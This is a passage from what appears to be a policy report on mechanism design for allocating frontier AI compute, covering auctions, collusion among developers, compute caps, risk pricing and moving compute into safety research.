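A truthful mechanism can still produce a poor allocation for society. Suppose A values a block at 10 and B values it at 6, with no rivalry between them, but A's training run exposes the public to a risk valued at 8. A second-price auction gives the block to A, and its regret is zero by the usual measure because A valued the block most. Society gains only 2 from this allocation, but would gain 6 if B received the block. Even the common rule in Gan's model has this problem, because it maximises the laboratories' joint payoff and excludes effects on consumers and everyone else.

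If the planner can estimate the harm independently, it can subtract that estimate from A's report, just as it subtracts the cost of power. A still has no reason to lie, because its report does not affect the deduction.

The planner has a harder problem if only A knows how much harm its run would do. Suppose the harm is either 2 or 8, with equal probability. A gains 10 from the block either way, so the net gain is 8 if the harm is 2, and 2 if the harm is 8. A should get the block only in the first case. But since A's own gain is the same in both cases, it would make the same report to win the block in either one.

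Jehiel and colleagues prove that when buyers privately know both their own value and the harm they would do to others, a buyer's chance of winning under any truthful mechanism cannot depend on the harm it reports. The seller can therefore take only the average harm into account. Here the average is 5, which leaves A with a net value of 5, so B always wins, even when A's run is safe. If B valued the block at only 4, A would always win, even when its run was dangerous. To do better, the planner needs evidence that does not depend on A's own report, such as tests of its models.

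Benefits to the public cause the opposite problem, because developers bid too little for compute that mainly helps others, such as compute for safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses much the same scenario to estimate the effect of moving a laboratory's compute from customers to safety research, especially early on. If customers gave up 11.5% of the services they would otherwise receive during the 18 months, the estimated probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in the milder case.

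A planner could discount compute for safety research, but it would then have to distinguish that research from work that makes models more capable. Gan considers this harder than distinguishing training from customer use. Some genuine safety research also makes models more capable, and laboratories would have an incentive to label as much of their work as possible as safety research.

### When one laboratory knows what another stands to lose

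In the examples so far, B knows exactly what it would lose if A won. In reality, B's loss depends on how good A's model will be, and A knows more about that than B does. Values are interdependent when one developer's private information affects what an outcome is worth to another.

Suppose A has a new training method that is equally likely to work or fail, and only A knows which. A gains 10 from the block either way. B gains 6 if it gets the block, but if A gets it, B loses 12 if the method works and 2 if it fails. B therefore expects to lose 7 if A wins, so it bids 6 + 7 = 13 and wins every time. When the method fails, A should have received the block, because their combined gain would have been 10 − 2 = 8 instead of 6.

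Jehiel and Moldovanu (2001) prove in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations* that, in general, no truthful mechanism can always choose the best outcome when values are interdependent and developers have several pieces of private information. The problem arises even when a planner only has to choose between type X and type Y chips for a pool that developers A and B share. Only A has tested the chips, so only A knows that X is worth x to it and Y is worth y. B cannot use X but would also gain y from Y. The planner should therefore choose Y if 2y is greater than x, but A prefers Y only if y is greater than x.

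The planner could offer A a bonus for choosing Y. The table shows what happens with a bonus of 3.

| x | y | Better choice for A and B together | A's choice with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | Y (6 against 5) | Y (6 against 5) |
| 5 | 1 | X (5 against 2) | X (5 against 4) |
| 9 | 5 | Y (10 against 9) | X (9 against 8) |
| 3 | 1 | X (3 against 2) | Y (4 against 3) |

The bonus should equal y, B's gain. But only A knows y, and A would exaggerate it if a higher report meant a larger bonus. If B knew its own gain, the planner could use B's report to set the bonus, as it does with VCG payments.

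Jehiel and Moldovanu express this as a condition on how a developer weighs its pieces of information. For A, one extra unit of y makes up for losing one unit of x, but for A and B together it makes up for losing two. A truthful mechanism can always choose the best outcome only if these rates are equal. They are equal if nobody's information affects anyone else's value, or if it affects everyone's value equally. Otherwise, they are equal only by coincidence. The theorem assumes that developers' information is statistically independent. It also rules out only perfect efficiency, so a planner might still get close to the best outcome if laboratories' information had little effect on one another.

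The theorem does not apply if each developer's private information is a single number. Suppose A knows only how well a training method works, and good news about it makes the block more valuable to both developers. If the news adds 2 to A's value and 1 to B's, A wants the block more, and the case for giving it to A is also stronger. Jehiel and Moldovanu show that suitable payments then make honesty and efficiency compatible. If the news instead adds 1 to A's value and 2 to B's, A still wants the block more, but the case for giving it to B is stronger, so A would hide the news.

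Even where such mechanisms exist, they may be less robust than ordinary VCG. Chung and Ely (2019) note that these mechanisms can have other equilibria, most of them inefficient, and look for conditions that make the efficient equilibrium more reliable. A single number also probably could not describe what a laboratory knows about the cost of a training run, when it will finish, and how capable and dangerous the model will be.

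McLean and Postlewaite (2015), in *A Dynamic Non-direct Implementation Mechanism for Interdependent Value Problems*, describe a solution that needs only small changes to VCG payments. It works when participants are "informationally small", which roughly means that each adds little to what the others collectively know. Three or four secretive laboratories are unlikely to meet this condition.

*An Assignment Problem with Interdependent Valuations and Externalities* (2023) proposes a mechanism that allows for both interdependent values and losses from rivals' success. The planner first pays participants rewards designed to make them report their information honestly. It then publishes what the reports imply, without revealing the reports themselves, and runs a VCG mechanism. With only three laboratories, however, each might be able to work out much of what its rivals reported.

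Mezzetti (2004), in *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, avoids the impossibility by delaying the final payments until participants have learned what the chosen outcome is worth to them. In the chip example, the planner would install the type that A recommends, let B use it, and then pay A whatever B says it gained. A's total would be x if it recommended X and 2y if it recommended Y, so A would want the type with the larger combined gain.

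The weakness is B's second report, which changes only what A receives, so B gets the same payoff whether or not it lies. A neutral participant might still tell the truth, but a rival that wanted A to have less money would say that it had gained nothing. *Dynamic Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Nath, Zoeter and colleagues, 2015) extends the method to repeated decisions and gives participants a positive reason to be honest at both stages. But it assumes that a participant the planner does not select gets a value of zero, which excludes the losses that a laboratory suffers when a rival wins.

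Participants may also refuse to join. *Efficient Bilateral Trade with Interdependent Values* (Kunimoto and Zhang, 2020) gives an example of a two-party sale in which a two-stage mechanism is efficient and truthful but cannot guarantee that both parties will want to take part. Delay would be another serious problem for frontier compute. A laboratory may need years to find out what it gained from its own training run or lost because of a rival's, and the planner would have to award many more clusters before it could settle the payments for the first.

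## Few bidders, long horizons and indivisible training runs

Even if frontier developers cared only about their own compute, they would be unusual bidders, because there are only a handful of them, each starts a few large training runs a year, and half a run is worth very little. Most of the guarantees described so far are strongest with many rounds, and several also need many bidders or compute divisible into small, interchangeable pieces.

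### Five developers and about 16 large runs a year

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five leading frontier developers. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs 1.0 million, and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, 0.6 million. Their shares of the combined total ranged from about 10% for SpaceXAI to 28% for OpenAI, so any of the five might be able to move prices by itself. The estimates are rough (DeepMind's figure could be from 1.0 to 2.5 million) and leave out Chinese developers and government programmes.

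Large runs are rare. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) discusses data that OpenAI published on 13 models it has trained since GPT-3.5 (2022). That is about one every four months, or more often if OpenAI left some out. If all five developers kept up this pace, they would start about 16 large runs a year. A projection by Epoch AI implies a similar rate. The first model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations appeared in February 2025, and Epoch AI expected about 30 by the start of 2027. A planner that awarded compute run by run would make about 80 awards in five years, not many more than in the 60-month examples, where most of the guarantees were too weak to be useful.

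The runs are also long. GPT-4's took 90 to 100 days, according to *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). By December 2025, a Microsoft data centre in Atlanta could have done about 70 runs of that size in the same time, but developers have used much of the extra capacity to train larger models. The largest run in Epoch AI's records was Grok 4's, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and larger ones have probably followed. Epoch AI expects the longest frontier runs to last about nine months by around 2027. A laboratory planning a longer run would do better to start later with newer chips and methods.

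Training compute has grown about fivefold a year. If that continued, a quota large enough for one frontier run at the start of a programme would cover only 1/625 of a frontier run four years later. A planner would have to keep redefining the block of compute it was awarding.

Laboratories use only part of their compute for such runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve customers and the other half for research and development. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs, and other laboratories show the same pattern. Many experiments are small enough to suit an ordinary multi-unit auction.

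### Patient developers

IAPD's proof relies on developers discounting later gains. Leaving out a constant, the limit that Dai and colleagues prove for the number of large lies in an epoch is

log(1 + K|E|⁴) / log(1/γ)

With five developers and γ = 0.9, this limit rules something out only if the epoch has more than about 220 rounds, because in a shorter epoch the limit exceeds the epoch's length.

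If a round lasts a week, a discount of 10% a round makes a gain a year away worth only 0.4% of the same gain today. Laboratories that sign compute contracts lasting several years are surely more patient, so the table uses a discount of 10% a year instead. Its figures are calculated from the formula above and do not appear in the paper.

| How often developers report | Shortest useful epoch, in rounds | In years |
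|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 220 | 220 |
| Once a month | 3,960 | 330 |
| Once a week | 20,400 | 390 |
| Once a day | 172,700 | 470 |

More frequent reports lengthen the period in which the proof cannot rule out lying. A developer benefits from a lie when the price next changes, so the deterrent is the wait in years, not in rounds. Measured in years, the period is about log(K|E|⁴) / 0.105 for any round length, and dividing it into more rounds increases |E|. Restoring the constant for a budget per round of 0.5 raises the weekly figure slightly, from 20,400 to 21,700.

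Some laboratories may be more impatient, perhaps because they expect the next two years to decide the race. But even for a developer that values a gain half as much for each year it is delayed, the epoch would have to last about 47 years with weekly reports. A five-year epoch would be long enough only if a developer valued a gain a year away at less than 1% of the same gain today.

On these figures, IAPD has no proof of honesty for patient developers, but that does not mean they would gain by lying. The proof assumes that one lie could improve a developer's result by the largest possible amount in every later round, while the effect of one report on the next price would usually be far smaller. Reports might therefore be nearly honest, but the simulations cannot settle this because they also set γ at 0.9 a round.

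Stronger penalties help little. If the planner made random offers a thousand times as often, the offers would replace about 6% of weekly auctions, and the shortest useful epoch would still be about 320 years. Mechanisms that benefit from patience, such as permanent exclusion after a failed audit or a promise of future compute, are a better approach. But a promise of compute in three years is a weak incentive for a laboratory that expects a rival to have won by then.

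### A run that needs every block

The multi-unit version of IAPD requires diminishing values, which an all-or-nothing run does not have. If a developer reports a higher value for a later block, the planner lowers that value to the smallest one reported for an earlier block. On IAPD's scale from 0 to 1, a developer whose run needs three blocks might truthfully report values of 0, 0 and 0.9. The planner lowers the 0.9 to 0, so the developer gets nothing.

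In this example, the planner has three blocks of compute and power is free. Developer A needs all three for a run worth 0.9, and could try to spread that value over the blocks. Developer B values a first block at 0.4 and a second at 0.1, and developer C values one block at 0.2. The best allocation gives all three blocks to A, since B and C together can produce only 0.7.

| A's report for each block | Blocks A receives | A's payment | A's gain | Total value |
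|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 and 0.9 (the truth) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3 | 2 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.45, 0.45 and 0.45 | 3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

If A divides its value evenly, it pays for two blocks it cannot use, which auction designers call the exposure problem. A does best by claiming that the blocks are worth 1.35 in total, but this works only because B values its first block at less than 0.45. If B valued it at 0.5, A would again end up with two useless blocks. A therefore has to guess B's value, which truthful payments were supposed to make unnecessary.

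One remedy is to make each block as large as a typical run. The planner could then run an ordinary single-block auction whenever a cluster becomes free, but the blocks would poorly suit developers whose runs are larger or smaller. The planner could also divide the pool into small blocks for experiments and whole clusters for final runs. Sivan and colleagues say that quotas without a guarantee suit exploratory work and jobs with flexible deadlines. They count most training jobs among these, but a final run that fills a data centre for months is harder to interrupt. The planner would also have to choose the split in advance, without a common price to show which part had scarcer compute.

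### Package bids and their costs

A more flexible remedy is a package bid, in which a developer names a set of blocks and a value for the whole set. A would bid 0.9 for three blocks and nothing for fewer. The planner would compare this with the 0.7 available from B and C, give A all three blocks and charge it 0.7. A package can also cover time, such as one cluster for nine consecutive months. Ausubel and Milgrom show in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* that with VCG payments, bidding honestly remains a dominant strategy whatever packages bidders want.

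Package auctions can require a lot of computation, because the number of possible packages grows exponentially with the number of different items. Having few bidders helps. If five developers each named 20 packages, there would be at most 21⁵, or about 4.1 million, combinations to check, which an ordinary computer can do easily. Developers would find it harder to decide what each package was worth, for instance two clusters for four months compared with one for eight. Ausubel and Milgrom agree that package auctions are complex but doubt that this explains why VCG is so rare, since Chile has used other package auctions to buy school milk and London has used them to buy bus services.

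Packages would also disrupt IAPD. The planner could no longer fill the blocks by taking the highest reported values one at a time, and the multi-unit proof of √T regret relies on that step. Random offers would also need a new design, since a refusal might leave a cluster idle for an entire run.

VCG with packages also lets losing bidders profit by colluding. In the example, B and C get nothing when everyone bids honestly. If each claims that one block is worth 0.9 to it, their combined claims exceed A's bid and they win. B pays nothing because, by the reported values, the others could have achieved only 0.9 without B, and C already claims to get that much by itself. C pays nothing for the same reason. B gains 0.5 and C gains 0.2, but the total value falls from 0.9 to 0.7.

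B and C must each trust the other to exaggerate too. If B exaggerated and C went back to reporting 0.2, they would still win, but B would pay 0.7 for blocks worth 0.5. Ausubel and Milgrom point out that one bidder can avoid this problem by entering under two names. A laboratory could use a startup that it secretly finances, much as Dish Network backed two separate bidders in the American spectrum auction.

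Losing bidders cannot profit in these ways when blocks are substitutes for every bidder, which roughly means that a higher price for one block never makes a bidder want fewer of the others. According to Ausubel and Milgrom, a single bidder that breaks this condition is enough to make both tricks possible for some values of the other bidders. A developer with an all-or-nothing training run breaks it, so the package bids that would let it describe its run honestly can also let its rivals cheat.

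The same feature can make prices very low even when everyone bids honestly. In another of their examples, one bidder offers $2 billion for a pair of licences, and two others offer $2 billion each for a single licence. The two single-licence bidders win and pay nothing. If they merged, they would have to pay $2 billion, so merging makes sense only if it adds more than that to the licences' value. Two laboratories that could save compute by training a model together would face a similar penalty.

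A planner could require the winners to pay, in total, at least as much as any group of losers would have offered. B and C would then have to pay 0.9 between them for blocks worth 0.7, so their trick would fail. But honesty would no longer be a dominant strategy, because each winner would want to report a lower value and leave the other to cover A's bid.

### One large developer can lower the price

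VCG can charge different amounts for identical blocks, and sometimes nothing, which a public planner might find hard to defend. A uniform-price auction charges every winner the same price per block, but a developer that buys many blocks can then gain by asking for fewer.

Suppose A and B are bidding for ten blocks of compute. A wants six and values each at $10 million, while B wants six and values each at $8 million. The price of every block is the highest losing bid. If both bid truthfully, A gets six blocks and B gets four. B's bids for two more blocks lose, so the price is $8 million and A gains $12 million. If A asks for only four blocks, B gets all six it wants, no bid loses, and the price falls to zero. A then gains $40 million, but the total value of the allocation falls from $92 million to $88 million.

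This is called demand reduction, and *On the Inefficiency of Standard Multi-Unit Auctions* (2013) finds it in both standard multi-unit formats other than Vickrey's.

The saving from understating demand grows with the number of blocks a developer keeps, so large developers have the most to gain. *On Framework and Hybrid Auction Approach to the Spectrum Licensing Procedure* (2009) cites Lawrence Ausubel and Peter Cramton's result that large bidders understate their demand more than small ones do. Small bidders therefore win some licences that are worth more to large ones.

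*On the Inefficiency of the Uniform Price Auction* (2012) puts a limit on this damage when bidders value each extra unit less than the last. If they know one another's values, avoid plainly bad strategies and settle on definite bids, the auction achieves at least 63% of the best total value. When values are private, the guarantee for ten blocks falls to about 26%. These are worst cases, and the example above lost only 4%. But the 63% guarantee does not cover bidders with all-or-nothing runs, because an extra unit is not always worth less to them than the last.

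With VCG payments, A would do better to ask for all six blocks. It would pay $16 million, the value of the two blocks that B loses because of A, and gain $44 million. B would pay nothing for its four blocks, since A has no use for them. VCG payments thus remove the incentive to ask for too few blocks within a round, but under IAPD a large developer can still do so to lower the shadow price in the next epoch.

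### Taking turns

Developers can also collude without packages. Suppose A and B each value a block at $10 million every month, and nobody else wants it. If they compete in a second-price auction, the winner pays $10 million and gains nothing. They could instead take turns, with one reporting its true value and the other reporting zero. Each would then get a block every second month and pay nothing except any charge for power.

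The second-price rule makes this agreement stable. If B breaks it in A's month, it must outbid A's honest report and pay $10 million, so it gains nothing. The planner loses no value as long as both developers need the block equally. But if B has a run ready in A's month and A does not, the block may go to the wrong developer. The false reports also enter the record that IAPD's fixed-point method uses to forecast demand.

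Dai and colleagues define equilibrium by what a single developer can gain when the others keep to their strategies, so their proof does not cover developers coordinating false reports. In their model, every developer sees all past reports, awards and payments, which would help colluding developers check on each other. The planner could keep past reports secret, since developers don't need them to play the near-truthful equilibrium. But with only five bidders, the winners and prices would reveal much about the reports, and rivals might not trust charges they could not check.

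Developers could coordinate their bids through a shared supplier or investor without talking to each other directly. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent most of it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers in 2026. SpaceX, which has its own laboratory, also rents compute to Anthropic and Google. A supplier can see when a customer reserves a large cluster and may be able to guess when that customer's next training run will begin. If it serves two developers, it could help them avoid bidding in the same month. An investor with stakes in both would gain from lower payments whichever of them won, and could ask one not to bid.

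The possible savings from collusion are large, though these links are not evidence of it. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's compute bill at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. If a planner supplied a tenth of that compute, an agreement that halved its price would save Anthropic about $500 million a quarter.

A minimum price would reduce the gain from collusion, although compute would sometimes sit idle because nobody was willing to pay that price. The planner could also make developers disclose their investors and suppliers, and treat closely linked developers as one bidder, but with only five developers this could leave too few bidders for an auction. Competition authorities could punish explicit agreements, but they would find it harder to prove that two developers had learned to avoid bidding against each other without an agreement.

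### A planner who can change the rules

Dai and colleagues assume that the planner can fully commit to its mechanism. If it cannot, developers have another reason to hide their needs, because the planner may use what they reveal against them. Economists call this the ratchet effect. The classic case is Soviet planning, in which a factory that beat its target could expect a higher one the next year.

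Suppose a block is worth $10 million a month to A and $4 million to its strongest rival. A reports honestly, pays $4 million and gains $6 million. After a few months, the planner sees how much A is willing to pay and sets a minimum price of $9 million, which cuts A's gain to $1 million. If A had reported $5 million from the start, it would still have won at $4 million, and the planner would have had no reason to set a minimum above $5 million. A loses by underreporting only if a rival values the block at between $5 million and $10 million.

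A planner that does not seek revenue can cause the same problem with quotas. A laboratory might discover how to train its next model with half the compute. If it asks for less, the planner may treat the smaller request as its normal need and cut its quota for later years. The laboratory would be safer asking for the old amount and using the surplus for low-value work, so other developers would go without compute that it no longer needed.

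A binding promise not to change the rules would prevent this, but frontier AI changes too quickly for a long promise to be wise. Cotra and colleagues report that OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, has been falling about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion by the third quarter of 2026. A planner that had fixed its rules for five years in 2023 would have had good reasons to rewrite them, and developers would have known it.

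The planner could make a narrower promise, fixing the rules for a year at a time and saying in advance what evidence it would use to revise them. It could also set each developer's terms using only its rivals' past reports, so that an honest report today could not directly raise the developer's own price later. With five developers, however, this could mean ignoring more than a quarter of the demand when setting terms for the largest. The planner also could not learn from rivals' reports that a laboratory had found a more efficient way to train.

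## Dividing a legal cap on frontier compute and checking its use

Under a legal cap, developers have no lawful substitute for compute, so the planner's rule for dividing the permitted amount determines who may train frontier models at all. No government has imposed such a cap, but in the second half of 2026, limits on frontier compute that had been proposed in open letters began appearing in draft laws.

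### Letters, minimum shares and bills

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to set the pace deliberately, according to Fortune (2026). They did not ask for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes. Their letter had 1,324 signatures when the programmer Simon Willison described it, and Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

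In a September letter (New York State Assembly, 2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the laboratories to agree among themselves on a pacing framework. The same month, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan notes that the accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed much more specific rules. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes four options:

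- A temporary pause, during which developers would have to spend all their compute on serving outside customers.
- Minimum shares, for example 70% of compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research whose results the developer publishes. That leaves 5% for research on capabilities.
- An age limit on the models that developers use for AI research, so that a model could not help with research until, say, nine months after its training ended.
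- A ceiling on risk, for example a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as outside assessors judge it.

The group thinks the risk ceiling would be best if a government could run it well, and also the hardest to run.

Gan's formula for how research speed depends on compute gives a rough estimate of how much the minimum shares would slow capability progress. In Gan's scenario, the race lasts 18 months and a laboratory puts 50% of its compute into capability research. With 5%, the same progress would take about 33 months. The AI Futures Project assumes that the published safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute, which would shorten this to about 28 months.

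A minimum share does not limit the amount of research compute. If a developer's total compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, 5% of its compute in two years will equal 80% of its total today. A developer could also raise its allowance by buying chips to serve customers. Under the 70/25/5 split, it must add 19 chips for other uses for each one it adds for capability research, which is much easier for a company with many customers.

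Three bills before the US Congress would regulate frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies the SAFE AI Act as the first to tackle pacing directly. The bill would let CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, require companies to keep within limits on the growth of capabilities or on "inputs to the development of frontier models", a category that includes compute. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Its sponsors describe it as a floor that leaves states free to go further (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

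SB 27, a California bill that appeared on 7 December, would limit the percentage of compute that the largest developers use for frontier research from April 2027. It would also make them wait before using a new model for that research (Mowshowitz, 2026, *RTFB*). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill and advised one of its co-sponsors, explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that it does not yet specify the percentage or the length of the wait. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he also wants speed limits and pacing in federal law.

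None of these rules requires developers to reveal what compute is worth to them. Pauses, fixed shares and waiting periods don't depend on that value, and neither does a risk ceiling, which depends on danger. The planner does need honest figures for how developers use their compute, which is a separate problem.

Tradable permits do use developers' private values, because a developer reveals something about its value when it buys or sells. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends, rather than forecasts, a scenario called Plan A, in which countries cap their total production of compute and robots, sell permits to the highest bidders and let companies trade them. Rodriguez and Cox report that the cap would allow one doubling a year and that the proceeds would fund a dividend for citizens. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) observes that this amounts to a tax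 on compute and robots combined with a basic income, but would be harder for companies to evade because they pay before they build.

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes a different market, which would cover running models but not training them. According to Paper Notes' summary of the paper, each company would receive free allowances in proportion to its computing output, adjusted by an industry benchmark for energy efficiency. This would reward efficient companies, but if the government kept updating the output figure, a company could get more allowances by running more jobs.

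### Five ways to divide a cap

Epoch AI estimates that the five leading developers were using the equivalent of 6.1 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. If a regulator halved this total and divided the remainder in proportion to past use, OpenAI would go from 1.7 million to 0.85 million and SpaceXAI from 0.6 million to 0.3 million. If it instead gave all five equal shares, each could use up to 0.61 million, so OpenAI would lose 64% and SpaceXAI would lose nothing.

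Neither rule takes account of who needs the compute most. The other three do, at least in principle, but each has its own weaknesses.

| Rule | What the planner must know | How developers could exploit it | Who gains most | What politicians decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past use | Each developer's use in a chosen period | Running extra jobs before the period ends | Today's largest developers | The period |
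| Equal shares | Which companies are separate developers | Registering subsidiaries | Small developers | Who qualifies |
| Auction | Who may bid | Collusion, hidden bidders, buying to block a rival | Developers with the most cash | Set-asides and the use of the revenue |
| Credits | A fair initial share for each developer | Lobbying over shares, secret resale | Whoever gets the largest share | The shares |
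| Shadow price with payments, as in IAPD | Every developer's consumption in each round | Moving the price, hiding consumption, collusion | Developers with cash, especially those whose runs use little of the capped resource | The total and the rules for revising it |

Politicians have influence under every rule, but with an auction or a shadow price they make most of their decisions before anyone knows who will win. When compute is divided by credits or past use, they can see which company gains from each choice of share or period, so lobbying is likely to be fierce.

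Emissions permits offer the best evidence on whether to give quotas away. When the United States began trading permits for sulphur dioxide in the 1990s, it gave most of them to power stations for free, based on the fuel they had burned in 1985–87. Congress passed the law in 1990, so nobody could inflate those figures in response. Frontier compute grows too fast for a baseline that old, and even a three-year-old one would leave out some developers. A recent baseline would be fairer, but developers might anticipate it and run wasteful jobs to raise their quotas.

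The European Union's carbon market, which opened in 2005, gave away at least 95% of its permits in its first phase. Because using a permit meant giving up the chance to sell it, power companies still raised electricity prices by much of the permits' market value, and they kept the gain. Governments had also based the number of permits partly on emissions forecasts that proved too high, and by 2007 permits from that phase were almost worthless. Since 2013, most European power producers have had to buy their permits at auction, while industries that compete with foreign producers still receive many for free.

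Free compute quotas would probably have the same effect. A laboratory short of chips would charge customers as much as they were willing to pay, whether or not its quota was free. An auction would at least give the public the value of the quotas. Laboratories would no doubt ask for free quotas because they compete with China, and the same argument about foreign competition has preserved free permits in Europe for two decades.

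Emissions markets are a poorer guide to who would end up with the permits. In an emissions market with many traders, permits tend to reach the companies that value them most, whoever received them first. A power company seldom cares which other company buys its permits, but rival laboratories care a great deal. In the earlier example, a block is worth $10 million to A and $6 million to B, and B loses $7 million if A gets it. If B receives the permit free, it will not sell for less than $13 million, and A will not pay more than $10 million, so B keeps it. B therefore keeps A out without paying anybody, whereas in an auction it would have paid the public $10 million.

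### A shadow price for public risk

Deducting a run's estimated harm from the developer's report, as described earlier, does not limit total risk. To do that, the planner could treat risk as a second resource with a fixed total and its own shadow price. Each request would then have an adjusted value of

v − λc − μr,

where λ is the price of power, c the power a run consumes, μ the price of risk and r the risk the run adds. IAPD already allows several constraints of this kind.

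In the earlier example, A has a value of 0.8 and consumes 0.9, while B has a value of 0.6 and consumes 0.3. If λ is 0.3 and there is no charge for risk, A wins by 0.53 to 0.51. Now suppose μ is 0.2 and assessors score the risk at 0.5 for A and 0.2 for B. B wins by 0.47 to 0.43 and pays 0.56, of which 0.04 is for risk. If the risk budget is 0.3 per round and the step size is 0.1, μ then falls to 0.19.

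The total must be a quantity that adds up over time, so Gan uses cumulative hazard, H, instead of probability, which does not add up this way. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a limit of 40% corresponds to a hazard budget of 0.51. Three companies that each add 0.01 a month would use up that budget in 17 months.

The risk scores cannot come from the developers. If A persuaded the assessors to lower its score from 0.5 to 0.2, its adjusted value would rise to 0.49 and it would win. The AI Futures Project suggests averaging the estimates of several independent assessors who have the same access as employees, and using the same weights for every company. It concedes that companies will pressure the assessors, and that a government could use their judgments to punish a company it disliked. A fixed compute share is harder to abuse this way because it applies to everyone equally.

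Even with honest scores, adjusting the price of risk by trial and correction is badly suited to catastrophic risk. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months of an 18-month race, so the price would drift down during the quiet months and be too low when the hazard rose. The proofs about regret also rely on later rounds to make up for early mistakes, which isn't possible if a mistake causes a catastrophe.

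A strict monthly ceiling avoids this drift, but keeping to it may require long delays. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies a regulator that promises both a ceiling on monthly risk and a 12-month limit on delay. A tight ceiling requires a certain amount of safety knowledge before the deadline, so the regulator can guarantee both only if it knows that safety research will progress at some minimum rate. Nobody can be confident of such a rate today. Pausing late does not help either, since it cannot undo an earlier breach.

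### Who should give up compute for safety

A planner could also reduce risk by moving compute into safety research. The compute could come from customers, who would lose services, or from capability research, which would then take longer to produce better models. Gan compares these two sources in a model with one laboratory and one regulator. The laboratory starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers, a split at which the assumed probability of catastrophe is again 75%.

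The hazard at any moment is

[h(F) + k(F) × Ḟ] × e^(−S).

F is the level of capability and Ḟ is the speed at which it rises. The term h(F) is the danger of using models at that level, which accumulates with every month spent at that level. The other term is the danger of training stronger models, which depends on how much capability the laboratory gains, not on how long it takes. S is the stock of safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the starting share cuts all later hazard to about 36% of what it would have been.

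More safety compute speeds up learning, with diminishing returns. If the extra compute comes only from customers, who lose 11.5% of their services, the safety share can rise from 5% to 14.8%. This nearly triples safety compute but makes learning only 36% faster. The laboratory does better to use more of the extra compute early, because knowledge gained early protects against more of the later danger. With the best timing that Gan tested, the probability of catastrophe falls to 51%. Plans that also slow capability research lower it by less than one further percentage point.

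Whether taking compute from customers sacrifices less service for the same reduction in hazard than taking it from capability research depends on what happens to research chips when the race is over. At the 14.8% safety share, taking compute from capability research reduces hazard by 25% more than taking the same amount from customers, because slower progress gives safety knowledge more time to build up. But slower progress also postpones the day when research chips become free to serve customers. The table shows how much cumulative hazard is removed by taking compute from each source, per unit of service customers lose.

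| After the race, research chips can | Compute taken from customers | Compute taken from research | Cheaper source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All serve customers | 0.084 | 0.062 | Customers |
| Not serve customers | 0.084 | 0.111 | Research |

The two sources cost the same if customers end up with 63.5% of the compute. Which source is cheaper also changes if capability research starts with more than about 64%. Gan reports that, according to Anthropic's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. For a laboratory like that, capability research is the cheaper source in either case, which supports limits on research compute like those in SB 27.

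The fall from 75% to 51% depends heavily on Gan's judgment of how productive safety research is. Gan set that productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the risk from 75% to 40%. If safety research is less productive than that, moving compute into it will reduce the risk by less. The model also assumes that the regulator can see how the laboratory uses its compute, and that the laboratory has no aims of its own.

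Gan's companion paper on competing laboratories, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, drops the last assumption. In its model, when a regulator makes three racing laboratories put 25% of their compute into safety, they raise capability research from 50% to 75% of their compute and leave none for customers. The probability of catastrophe falls only to 53.6%. Real laboratories would not abandon their customers, whose payments Gan leaves out of the model, but they could plausibly shift some compute from customers to research. A minimum for safety works better with a minimum for customers, as in the AI Futures Project's proposal, because laboratories then cannot replace lost research compute by taking it from customers.

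A common limit on research lowers the probability more. If all three laboratories accept the best shared research rate that delays them by no more than 12 months, they put 7.7% of their compute into capability research and the probability falls to 47%, even with safety still at 5%. A laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less, because its rivals only partly match its slowdown. The laboratories would also have reason to break a voluntary agreement, since each gains by speeding up while the others hold back.

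### What meters, cloud records and auditors can establish

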